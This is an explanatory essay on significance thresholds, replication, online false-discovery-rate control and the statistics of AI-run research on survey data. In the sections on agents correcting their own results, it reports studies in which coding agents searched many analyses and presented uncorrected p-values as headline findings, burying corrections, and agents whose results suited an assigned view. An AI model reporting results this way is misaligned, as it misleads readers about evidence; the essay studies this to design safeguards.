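A strict significance threshold works only with large samples, because almost no real effects would pass it in small ones. Detecting the strongest variant found in one large study of depression would take about 34,100 people for 80% power at p < 0.05, and about five times as many at p < 5 × 10⁻⁸. Candidate-gene studies of interactions with the environment had a median of 345 participants.

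The second cohort seems to have done less to prevent chance findings. To save money, early genome-wide studies often tested every variant in some participants and only the most promising ones in the rest. Researchers usually treated the second stage as a separate test, but *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol et al., 2006) recommended combining the data from both stages. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that a separate test accounts for whether a variant passed the first stage but ignores how strong its first-stage result was.

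Suppose a study divides its participants into equal halves and a real variant has an expected z-statistic of 4 in each half. About 1,000 of a million variants pass a first screen at p < 0.001. The table gives the chance of finding the real variant by three methods that each limit the chance of any false positive to about 5%.

| Method | Threshold for a discovery | Chance of finding the variant |
|---|---|---|
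| Test the second half alone | 0.05/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% |
| Combine both halves for variants that passed the screen | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 54% |
| Test every variant in everyone | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 58% |

As reading DNA became cheaper, more researchers tested all their participants. *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication* (Huffman, 2018) compared two teams that used UK Biobank to study how heart rate responds to exercise. One used all the data for discovery. The other split the data into a discovery group of about 40,000 people and a replication group of about 27,000. Only half of the regions that were significant in its full dataset were also significant in its discovery group. No other dataset of similar size was available for replication. Huffman concluded that journals need not always require a separate replication for common variants, but urged more caution with rare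 ones.

Testing all participants together leaves the winner's curse in the estimates, because the exaggerated first estimate remains part of the average. Palmer and Pe'er raise this objection to joint analysis. A separate cohort gives a less biased estimate of the effect's size.

The effect of sharing full results is the hardest to judge. At least 58% of the papers that Palmer and Pe'er collected left out information needed to verify their claims of replication, so findings could replicate without good reporting. But sharing lets teams combine their data into larger samples, and O'Sullivan and Ioannidis used shared results to check old findings without asking the original teams.

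Requiring replication may also have created a new kind of selection. Palmer and Pe'er found that papers in prestigious journals, especially *Nature Genetics*, replicated more of their findings than expected from their statistical power. Editors may have favoured papers whose replication stage happened to go well.

### Biases that replicate

A second cohort can expose errors peculiar to the first, such as a fault in one laboratory's equipment, but not a bias that both cohorts share. The best-known example of a shared bias in genetics is population structure, which arises when groups with different ancestry also have different rates of a disease for other reasons.

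Suppose a population consists of two equal groups. A harmless variant makes up 20% of the copies in the first group and 40% in the second. Because of diet, 10% of the first group and 20% of the second have a disease. Two-thirds of the patients then come from the second group, so the variant's frequency is 33.3% among patients and 29.4% among healthy people. The odds ratio is 1.2, about the size of a typical real effect. Any other sample from the same population will show the same false link, and a larger one will make it more significant.

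Geneticists can often correct for differences in ancestry because they can infer a person's ancestry from the rest of their DNA. They can also compare relatives, who share ancestry, though Kraft and colleagues point out that family studies are expensive and have biases of their own. Most fields have no such general measure of background differences. The CONFIRM system for brain scans therefore combines its replication requirement with a check for differences between scanners and sites.

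Huffman warns that two halves of one biobank are not truly independent, because the same organisation collected and processed all the data.

### When nobody can count the hypotheses

The genetics threshold corrects for a million tests, which cover every common variant, but only for one trait measured in one way. The two UK Biobank teams studied how quickly heart rate recovers after exercise, but one measured it after a minute and the other at five earlier points. The second team tightened its threshold to 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ to allow for its six traits. If a team tried many definitions and reported only one, readers could not make that correction. The 2007 working group warned about researchers who change the definition of a trait until the result is significant.

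In an AI-run study of survey data, almost every choice is of this kind. The genome limits how many variants a genetic study can test, but there is no similar limit on the outcomes, subgroups and models an agent might try. No standard threshold can therefore replace a fresh test, so the second cohort matters more in fields that use survey data than in genetics.

Skol and colleagues' advice to combine the stages does not transfer either, and the claim must be judged on the fresh data alone. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 independent analyses of data with no real effects and keeps the best, which will typically have a z-statistic of about 3.4. An equally large fresh sample then shows no effect, with z = 0. The combined z-statistic is 3.4/√2 = 2.4, or p = 0.016, which looks like a discovery if nobody knows about the other 999 analyses.

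The rule about testing the same variant in the same direction can be applied in other fields, but it needs more detail there. A geneticist can name a variant exactly, whereas an agent studying survey data would need a full pre-analysis plan before the second test. The second sample should also be large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the first estimate. UK Biobank made that possible for many common traits, but few other fields have a second dataset of that size.

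## Can a complete log be used to correct the results?

Geneticists could agree on one threshold because they knew roughly how many common variants there were to test. Nobody has a similar count of the tests an AI agent could run, but the agent can log the ones it does run. If the log is complete and lists 25 tests, the obvious correction is Bonferroni's, which accepts the reported result only if p is at most 0.05/25 = 0.002. The CONFIRM system for brain scans corrects for the number of tests in this way.

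This is sound if someone fixed the 25 tests before seeing the data. But an agent usually decides whether to run another test after seeing the last result, so the number of tests depends on the data. Suppose an agent tests unrelated outcomes one at a time on data with no real effects. After each test it divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, and it stops as soon as a result passes that threshold. The chance of a false positive is 5% on the first test, 2.5% on the second and 1.7% on the third, and these chances accumulate. If the agent can run up to 100 tests, it has a 23% chance of reporting a false finding, even though its log is complete and it corrected for every test in it.

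The count of tests can also be too low because a researcher can look at the data and choose what to test without running a test. In Gelman and Loken's example, a researcher compares the averages for men and women and then tests only the women. The log would contain one test, so a correction based on the count would change nothing.

In other cases the count is too high. If an agent runs one regression 40 times with slightly different control variables, the 40 p-values will be almost the same, and the chance that at least one is a false positive will be barely above 5%. Multiplying each p-value by 40 would turn p = 0.01 into 0.40 and could hide a real effect. It would also discourage agents and their users from checking whether a result is robust, since every check would make the result look weaker.

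### An error budget

The agent that stops at its first success goes wrong because its thresholds (0.05, 0.025, 0.0167 and so on) add up to far more than 0.05. Online control of the false discovery rate prevents this by giving the search a limited budget. "Online" means that hypotheses arrive one at a time and each gets a final decision before the next arrives. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) compares the budget to an investment. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery restores some of it, so a search that keeps making discoveries can continue indefinitely without its thresholds shrinking towards zero. Discoveries can restore the budget because the false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false, and one false finding is a smaller share of twenty discoveries than of two.

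Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, studied a simple rule of this kind called LORD, for "levels based on recent discovery". Sargsyan built a version of it into software for AI-run research. The threshold for test number t is

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ).

Here α is the target false discovery rate and W₀ is the starting budget, which must be smaller than α. The sum runs over all earlier discoveries, and τ is the number of the test that produced each one. The γ values are fixed fractions that add up to no more than 1 and spread the budget over time. In Sargsyan's version, the first five are 0.05352, 0.01164, 0.00991, 0.00824 and 0.00699.

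In Sargsyan's example, an agent tries five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. The p-values are made up for illustration. The target α is 0.05 and the starting budget W₀ is 0.005, so α − W₀ is 0.045.

| Test | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 × 0.05352 = 0.00027 | 0.00009 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.005 × 0.01164 + 0.045 × 0.05352 = 0.00247 | 0.04784 | No |
| 3 | 0.005 × 0.00991 + 0.045 × 0.01164 = 0.00057 | 0.00001 | Yes |
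| 4 | 0.005 × 0.00824 + 0.045 × (0.00991 + 0.05352) = 0.00290 | 0.32467 | No |
| 5 | 0.005 × 0.00699 + 0.045 × (0.00824 + 0.01164) = 0.00093 | 0.13846 | No |

The second p-value, 0.048, would be significant at the usual 0.05 level but is far above its threshold of 0.0025. The discovery in test 1 raised that threshold to nine times the first one. A Bonferroni correction for five tests would use 0.01 for each. LORD is stricter because it reserves some of the budget for tests not yet planned.

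The order of the tests matters. A p-value of 0.001 would count as a discovery if it were submitted second but not if it were submitted third, so an agent must not be able to choose the order after seeing its p-values.

Discoveries also refill the budget whether or not they are interesting. An agent that first confirmed ten undisputed facts, such as that taller people weigh more, would have a threshold of 0.0052 on its eleventh test. Without those discoveries, the threshold would be 0.000018. The false discovery rate would still be under control, but partly because the ten obvious findings count among the discoveries. Whoever runs the budget should therefore decide which kinds of hypothesis can refill it.

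### What the budget achieves and assumes

Sargsyan simulated a search through 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Rule | False share of discoveries | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 for every test | 41% | 64% |
| LORD with a 5% target | 1.1% | 29% |

On average LORD found about 58 real effects and fewer than one false one. It was stricter than its target required because it uses its starting budget so slowly that only 38% would have been gone after 10,000 tests without a discovery. If all 2,000 p-values had been available at once, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have found about 40% of the real effects with a false discovery rate of 4.5%. An online rule is therefore worth the real effects it misses only when results must be judged before the search is over.

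Sargsyan also proved LORD's guarantee in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof shows that the false discovery rate stays at or below the target when the thresholds do not depend on earlier discoveries. For the version with refills, it shows the slightly weaker result that the expected number of false discoveries is at most 5% of the expected number of all discoveries (counting a search with no discoveries as having one). The full guarantee with refills still depends on Javanmard and Montanari's proof on paper.

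Two of the proof's four assumptions are that the thresholds stay within the budget and that each depends only on earlier results. Sargsyan's software enforces both, because it computes the thresholds itself and does not let the agent test a hypothesis without updating the budget.

The third assumption is that the p-values are valid, because the budget can't make up for wrong ones. Sargsyan first used a common test for comparing prediction programs that treats overlapping data as if they were independent. When there was no real difference, the test gave p < 0.05 in 37% of trials instead of 5%. On actual wine data, it gave p-values below 0.0001 for three ideas, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test of the same ideas gave 0.125, 0.25 and 1.0.

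The fourth assumption is that the p-value of a true null hypothesis is independent of everything that happened before. An agent chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result, so a second test on the same records would break this assumption. Sargsyan therefore tests each hypothesis on its own slice of held-out data, which no earlier test has used. (When Sargsyan ran AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the held-out files, the code could not read them.) The slices soon become small. With 100,000 held-out records split evenly among 2,000 hypotheses, each test would get 50 records.

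Because of this assumption, LORD can't correct the results of most finished searches. If a log lists 300 regressions on one survey, all the p-values come from the same respondents, and the agent picked many of the regressions after seeing the results of others. LORD is a procedure for running a search, so a data holder would have to set it up before the agent starts.

Later methods relax the assumption somewhat. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to p-values that are positively related to others nearby in the sequence. *e-GAI* (2025) allows more complicated dependence by replacing p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. But discoveries no longer refill its budget, because the later effect of a false discovery could not be measured reliably.

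Javanmard and Montanari also warn that the false discovery rate is an average. The share of false discoveries in any one search can be much higher than 5%, which matters to someone reading a single AI-run study.

### Agents that correct their own results

An agent that knows how many tests it ran might be able to correct the results itself. The economists Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich examined this in *Inference after coding agents*, published in November 2026. They simulated 100 randomized trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two times. The programme affected none of the outcomes. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed a compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study, and they let it choose the outcome, the participants and the control variables.

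OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 54%. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result about 60% of the time, so at least the first three agents almost certainly also searched through subgroups or statistical models.

The agents often corrected for multiplicity. Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a correction to nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests by their own count, and Luna did so for 58% of its significant findings. But they always submitted an uncorrected p-value as the main finding. No agent gave the corrected figure in the opening of its written report for more than a quarter of its significant findings, so a reader in a hurry would usually have missed it.

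Even a prominent correction would have relied on a poor count of specifications. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol the data from the economists David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Sol reported a rise in employment with p = 0.027. It counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's, which raised the p-value to 0.70.

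When the researchers reran Sol on random parts of the data, its count of analyses ranged from 6 to 194, and between 25% and 36% of the reruns settled on an analysis that was not among the original 26. Sol's list therefore omitted analyses that it would have reported if the data had been slightly different, which is the gap in logs that Gelman pointed out. But correcting for the 26 listed analyses is enough to make the finding no longer statistically significant. Adding the missing ones would raise the p-value further. The reruns produced 129 different analyses, and correcting for only 38 would raise the p-value to 1.

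### Rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring how much the agent's choice depended on the result. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with p-value u. If the analysis had been fixed in advance and there was no effect, the chance of a p-value that small would be u. But the agent selected the analysis, so the relevant chance is that of such a small p-value given that the agent selected it. By Bayes' rule,

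P(p ≤ u | selected) = P(p ≤ u) × P(selected | p ≤ u) / P(selected) = u × λ,

where λ = P(selected | p ≤ u) / P(selected). This ratio, the selection multiplier, compares how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks at least this good with how often it chooses it overall. If the agent would have picked the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If it tends to pick the analysis when the result is favourable, λ is above 1 and the p-value has to rise.

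The researchers estimate λ in four steps.

1. They draw many random subsamples of the original data, often a tenth of its size, and run the agent's final code on each. This is cheap because the code already exists.
2. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value of u or less, and the rest.
3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on some subsamples from each group and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
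4. They combine the two frequencies, giving the favourable group weight u and the rest weight 1 − u, to get the overall chance of selection.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. On reruns it chooses the same analysis in 50% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The overall chance of choosing that analysis is 0.03 × 0.50 + 0.97 × 0.20 = 0.209, so the multiplier is 0.50/0.209 = 2.4. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is no longer significant.

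A result can also remain significant after the correction. In one application, the user works at a pro-immigration think tank and asks Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare, using survey data from 46 countries. Luna tried six outcomes and chose support for helping the unemployed, which was lower where there were more immigrants (p = 0.0123). On reruns, Luna chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The multiplier was 2.42, which raised the p-value to 0.0299. A Bonferroni correction for the six outcomes in the log would have raised it further, to 0.074, because it assumes the worst case, in which the agent always reports a significant result if it finds one.

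Correcting for the number of logged tests can also be too lenient. If an agent reports an unusual analysis on only 1% of datasets, and only when the result looks good, the multiplier can be as high as 100, even if the log contains just 20 tests.

This method uses the log to rerun the agent from the start under the same conditions, which requires the data, the exact prompt, the model version and its settings. Nobody needs to count the analyses in the log or list the ones the agent might have run.

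### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on Luna, using the simulated trials in which the programme had no effect and others in which it raised employment by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points. They counted a corrected result as significant only if the upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

| Share of datasets with a significant result | No effect | Smaller effect | Larger effect |
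|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's own p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected with 240 reruns | 2% | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| Luna's chosen analysis on new data of the same size | 4–6% | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Test of employment chosen in advance | 5% by design | 78.8% | 99.0% |

With 640 reruns, the corrected false-positive rate was 5.1%. It was 5.9% on data from three published economics experiments in which the researchers had replaced the real treatment with a meaningless one. The correction removed nearly all the false findings, but it also missed many real effects. A test on fresh data found more of them, so it is usually the better choice when a second dataset is available. The correction is most useful when there is only one dataset and the search has already used all of it.

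In 19 of 99 simulated trials without an effect, no rerun chose Luna's original analysis. The method then gives no corrected p-value, and the researchers count the result as not significant. This is a serious limit for open-ended work, because the proof assumes that the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again, and a prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different one almost every time.

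The prompt also has to be chosen without using the data. If a user tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best result, the reruns measure only the agent's selection under that prompt and don't correct for the user's selection among the ten. A record of all the prompts would show that the user had selected among them, but would not correct the p-value.

Another assumption is that the agent selects results from small subsamples much as it does from the full data. This may fail because patterns are harder to detect in small samples. If a competing outcome has a z-statistic of 3 in the full data, it will have one of only about 1 in a tenth of the data, and an agent drawn to it in the full data may ignore it in the subsample. Running more replays makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

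The researchers must also rerun the same model, because behaviour changes between versions. In a replication of an earlier experiment, 22 of 37 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents told to favour or oppose immigration found significant effects that suited their assigned view, compared with none of 40 Sonnet 5.5 agents. If a developer withdraws a model, nobody can correct its results this way.

Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent's code is correct and that it describes its analysis accurately, because the reruns use those descriptions to determine whether two analyses match. The method needs independent units, such as people or whole countries, so it does not cover ordinary time series. The agents must also not notice anything odd about the data. In early trials, some spent part of their analysis trying to explain why the data had fewer rows than the documentation listed, so the researchers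 began changing the documentation to match each subsample.

Reruns are expensive compared with a Bonferroni correction, which is free. The simulations used 240 or 640 reruns per dataset, the immigration study used 1,000, and Luna's analysis of the minimum-wage data used about 3,000. At the $3.17 per run that Gao and Xiao paid, 240 reruns would cost about $760 and 3,000 would cost about $9,500. For a randomized trial, repeating the search on shuffled treatment labels takes only about 20 runs. But this tests whether the treatment has any effect, while the multiplier corrects the agent's specific claim.

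### Corrections that don't depend on the agent's choice

Researchers can report every defensible analysis instead of choosing one. In a specification curve, they run all of these analyses and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. They can then shuffle the data many times to see how often at least as many significant results would arise if there were no effect. Shuffling accounts for correlation between the analyses, which a simple count of significant results can't do.

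The curve still depends on who writes the list of specifications. An agent's log is a poor source for that list, because the agent picked later specifications after seeing earlier results. Gunsilius and colleagues show a related problem with a method that compares a finding with all the analyses that differently prompted agents try on the same data. Across 60 runs on the immigration question, Luna estimated 811 analyses, and about 12% of them had a z-statistic at least as negative as the original one. The original finding looked quite ordinary by that standard, but adding more agents with an anti-immigration prompt could make it look even more ordinary without any change in the data. A curve shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, but it doesn't give the chance of a false finding unless the list was fixed in advance.

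Negative controls address a different source of error. A negative control is a question whose answer is known to be no effect, such as whether a drug causes an injury it could not plausibly cause. OHDSI, an international network that studies health records, calibrates its results by running the same analysis on dozens of these questions. If the estimates are centred away from zero, or vary more than chance would explain, the method is biased, and the researchers adjust the p-value for the question they care about.

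Suppose a study estimates that a drug raises the log odds of stomach bleeding by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. The z-statistic is 2.5 and p is 0.012. On the negative controls, the same method gives an average of 0.15 instead of zero, with a spread of 0.2 beyond ordinary sampling error. The calibrated z-statistic is (0.5 − 0.15)/√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 1.24, and p rises to 0.22.

This can catch confounding, such as doctors giving a drug mainly to sicker patients, which neither correcting for the number of tests nor rerunning the analysis would remove. It works only if the controls have biases similar to those in the real question. It also misses selection unless the agent repeats its whole search on every control. In the simulated employment trials, Luna's chosen analyses gave false positives on only 4–6% of new datasets without an effect, so calibrating the final code alone would not have revealed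 the error, which came from how Luna had chosen that code.

If there is no log and no way to rerun the analyst, readers can demand stronger evidence from everyone. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, point out that correcting for a known number of attempts invites researchers to make more. They model a researcher who collects a sample, tests it, and starts again until a result is significant or time runs out, and they look for a p-value threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at 5% after the researcher adapts to it. Using evidence on how studies progress in medicine and the social sciences, they conclude that it should be about a fifth of the usual threshold. A two-sided test at the 5% level would then require p < 0.01, or a z-statistic of 2.57 instead of 1.96. The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking* (2026), gives the same one-fifth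 rule for medical science.

The rule is simple and remains safe when the attempts are positively correlated. But it also penalizes honest researchers, because a single planned test with 80% power at the usual threshold has only 59% power at the stricter one.

The one-fifth rule is also too lenient for AI agents. It corresponds to a researcher who has about an 80% chance of finishing each further attempt before time runs out, and who makes about five attempts on average. An agent that can run another analysis in seconds will nearly always finish. In the same model, p must be below about 0.0005 if the chance of finishing is 99%, and below about 0.00005 if it is 99.9%. No fixed threshold will be strict enough for every agent, because little except the user's patience limits the number of attempts.

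## What happens when automated systems register studies by the thousand?

Studies can produce many false findings even if nobody searches for significant results. Suppose AI agents register 10,000 hypotheses, 5% of which are true. They run only the planned test for each hypothesis, with 80% power, and report every result. At the 0.05 level, they detect 400 of the 500 real effects but also get 475 false positives from the 9,500 false hypotheses. More than half of their 875 discoveries are therefore false, but a reviewer who compared each article with its plan would find no discrepancies.

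Agents can already produce papers at this scale. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project had generated 1,000 economics papers by 13 April 2026, according to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026).

A stricter threshold removes many of the false discoveries, but also some of the real ones.

| Rule for a discovery | Power | True discoveries | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 80% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
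| p < 0.005 | 50% | 250 | 48 | 16% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg across all 10,000 tests | 28% | 142 | 7 | 5% |
| Bonferroni across all 10,000 tests | 4% | 20 | 0.05 | Under 1% |

Repeating the 875 significant studies on new samples of the same size would work better than any of these, but somebody would have to collect those samples. If a claim had to reach p < 0.05 again in the same direction, about 320 real effects and 12 false ones would pass.

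At a significance threshold of 0.05, the expected share of discoveries that are false depends on power and on the proportion of hypotheses that are true, not on how many are registered. If agents registered only 100 hypotheses and five were true, the expected false share would still be 54%. Automation probably lowers the proportion that are true. A researcher who must spend a year on a question has reason to pick a plausible one, whereas an agent can register every pair of variables in a survey. If only 1% of hypotheses were true, the expected false share would be 86%.

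### Hundreds of papers from one survey

An early case of mass-produced papers involves NHANES, a US government health survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the data, and software packages extract them automatically. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers using NHANES data to link a single predictor to a single health condition. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) drove the rise, though they did not try to determine who or what wrote any particular paper.

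Depression was the condition studied most often, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant link from a different study, and none corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are related. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant.

That result depends on the assumed number of tests. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would keep all 28 links if these were the only tests, because the list contains only significant results and the largest p-value is 0.044. If researchers had tried 100 predictors and left the other 72 unpublished, it would keep 13. It would keep the same 13 if they had tried 300, because those links all have p-values of 0.002 or less.

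A very small p-value does not rule out confounding, and a paper that fails the correction can still be influential. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, describe three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 15 times as many citations as the more careful analysis.

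Maupin and colleagues also found 411 papers that repeated one another, covering only 156 pairs of predictor and condition. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024. One pair, a diet and lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease, appeared in six papers in a year. All six drew on the same survey, so a chance pattern in its sample could appear in every one, and a reader could mistake the repetition for six separate confirmations.

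The problem extends beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, checked 36 health datasets and flagged nine for sudden growth in papers and increasingly formulaic titles. Papers that mentioned these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. The extra papers are not necessarily all bad, because Spick and colleagues did not assess them individually and some datasets had released new material.

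They recommend controlled access to data and compulsory preregistration. Requiring applications doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Researchers already had to apply for one of the nine datasets, a survey of older people in China, and papers using it still nearly tripled. Compulsory preregistration would limit some kinds of selection. For example, 10 of 14 NHANES papers on one measure of inflammation used only some of the available years, and a preregistered plan could have fixed the years in advance. But preregistration would not make the hypotheses any more likely to be true.

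Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. This policy also excludes careful studies that need no other dataset.

### How an open dataset decays

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, start with an example. A researcher tests two relationships in one dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. After a Bonferroni correction for two tests, only the first is significant. If the researcher instead tests only the first relationship and shares the data with a colleague who tests the second, each has run one test and both report a discovery, even though the data and p-values are the same.

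They then used real data from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of brain scans and behavioural measures. They tested whether each of 182 behavioural measures was related to the thickness of the brain's outer layer in each of 68 regions, a total of 12,376 tests. In the table, each behavioural measure counts as a separate paper, with the false discovery rate controlled within its 68 tests. The last three rows are averages over random orders of the papers.

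| Correction for the other papers | Significant findings | Papers with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,376 tests corrected together | 2 | 2 |
| None | 44 | 30 |
| Alpha-debt | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Alpha-investing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Alpha-spending | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Nobody knows which of the 44 findings are real, so the table shows how much the correction matters but not how many errors it prevents.

The three named methods share an error budget among successive users. Under alpha-spending, each user takes part of a fixed total. In Thompson and colleagues' version, each takes half of what remains, so the first user tests at 0.025 and the tenth at about 0.00005. Alpha-investing returns some of the budget after each discovery, as LORD does. Alpha-debt divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far, the rule that gave a lone agent a 23% chance of a false finding in 100 tests.

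Under all three, later users generally face stricter thresholds, so discoveries become harder to make from the dataset over time. Thompson and colleagues call this dataset decay. An agent that submits 500 weak hypotheses on the day of release could make the threshold almost impossible to meet for a doctor with a good question a year later.

Thompson and colleagues concluded that no method can keep data open, avoid penalizing the people who share them, and hold the error rate steady all at once. Alpha-debt lets the error rate gradually rise. The other two methods need a record of every test, which is impossible to keep once people can download the data and leave null results unreported.

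### Charging users for tests

*Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes a way to stop the decay. In its quality preserving database, a manager runs every test, and users compensate for the error budget their tests consume by supplying new data or giving the manager money to collect it.

In their example, researcher A needs 857 records to detect a certain effect with 90% power at the 0.05 level. Researcher B has used 0.001 of the 0.05 budget, which leaves A with 0.049. At that level A would need 863 records to keep the same power, so B has to supply the six extra records.

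To make this work indefinitely, the manager lets users use a fixed fraction of the remaining budget for each record they add. If the fraction is 0.1%, a user who adds ten records can use about 1% of what is left, or 0.0005 of an untouched budget of 0.05. The budget shrinks but never reaches zero. The thresholds get stricter as it shrinks, but the database also grows, and the same effect can produce a smaller p-value in a larger sample.

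Aharoni and Rosset also tested a version where discoveries refill the budget. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100 requests to a database that began with 2,000 records, and 10% of the hypotheses were true. In every simulation, tests were free from the 78th request onward. Agents that submit mostly false hypotheses would refill the budget less often and would probably have to keep paying.

This charge has an advantage over a limit on each user. It applies to each test, so dividing 100 tests among 100 copies of an agent or 100 accounts does not reduce the total charge.

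Users cannot explore the data, because the manager keeps them hidden, so Aharoni and Rosset suggest using the database for replication. Geneticists, for example, would search their own data for variants linked to diabetes and then test the best ten on the shared database. The method also assumes that all records have the same quality and come from one population, so a survey from 1999 could not add people recruited later. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* calls this a critical limitation.

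### Registering many plans and reporting one

A public register is supposed to reveal selective reporting, but researchers can still report selectively if registering many studies takes little effort. Someone who registers and tests 59 independent hypotheses, all false, has a 95% chance of at least one significant result. They can publish that result with a genuine plan, dated before the data existed, and never mention the other 58 studies. An embargo on the unused plans would make the omission harder to notice.

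Registering a study for a language model that hasn't been released yet doesn't prevent this either. Thomas and colleagues found that even if a researcher strategically picks one prompt and setting to register, at least 60% of false effects fail to carry over to the next model. But a researcher who registered all 11 of Thomas and colleagues' combinations of prompt and setting as separate studies would have had a false effect to publish on four of the six models released afterwards.

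One remedy is to tie each registration to an accountable person. Suchak and colleagues want data providers to require authors to print an auditable account number in their papers, and UK Biobank already uses application numbers. If registers also recorded these numbers, a reader could see that a study was one of 59 from the same account. Paper mills could get around this by spreading registrations across their customers' accounts, since they already sell places on author lists.

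Compulsory reporting of results would be harder to evade. In the example of 10,000 hypotheses, chance alone should produce at most about 500 significant results. If all the results were public, anyone could work out that roughly 375 or more of the 875 discoveries were real, though not which ones. Economists often leave registered hypotheses without a public result because a project failed or they have not finished the analysis. These reasons apply less to an agent analysing existing data, because software can post the result as soon as the run ends. A register could refuse new plans from an account with overdue results.

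Fees and limits would make the trick harder. At $50 a plan, 59 plans would cost $2,950, which would deter a student more than a company. A limit on plans per person would also restrict honest researchers who use agents to test many hypotheses and report them all. A budget attached to the dataset would be fairer to them, because it restricts what they can claim rather than how many hypotheses they can test.

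### Which tests belong together?

Some researchers reject correcting for multiple comparisons across separate studies. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that no adjustment for multiple comparisons is needed. Such adjustments treat chance as the default explanation for what researchers observe, and he thought this undermines empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He would rather follow up some leads that turn out to be wrong than miss real effects.

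Rubin argues more narrowly that researchers need a correction if they would claim success when any one of several tests was significant. If each test concerns its own hypothesis, the error rate for each claim remains 5%. For example, a study of cadmium and depression does not become less reliable because someone else has tested whether exercise prevents gout.

For unrelated questions this seems right, and the base-rate calculation supports it, since the false share was 54% with both 100 and 10,000 hypotheses. Readers should worry about how plausible the hypotheses were, which they can't learn from the number of tests. But the argument doesn't justify registering 59 plans and publishing whichever one succeeds, since any of the 59 would have counted as a success. It is also little help to a reader of the 875 discoveries, who wants to know how many are false rather than the error rate of each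 test.

Statisticians call a set of tests that share one error rate a family, and the significance threshold for each test depends on which tests the family includes. The latest NHANES release has over 700 variables. If each test is its own family, the threshold is 0.05. If the family is depression paired with every other variable, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00007. If the family is every possible pair of 700 variables, the threshold is 0.0000002.

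Thompson and colleagues don't try to settle what counts as a family of tests, but they argue that neither waiting between tests nor giving the second test to someone else is enough to create a new one. Otherwise, researchers could avoid correcting for multiplicity by waiting or crowdsourcing the tests. By the same reasoning, giving a test to a fresh copy of an agent isn't enough either. Their rule of thumb is that tests belong together if they would have belonged together had one person run them all at once.

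Researchers benefit from defining small families, so they are poorly placed to set the definition. Thompson and colleagues would let them justify their choice in the paper, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* warns that AI can mechanically produce the explanations that journals require. The data holder is better placed because it can set the rule before anyone has a result to defend, and it can count the claims if it controls access.

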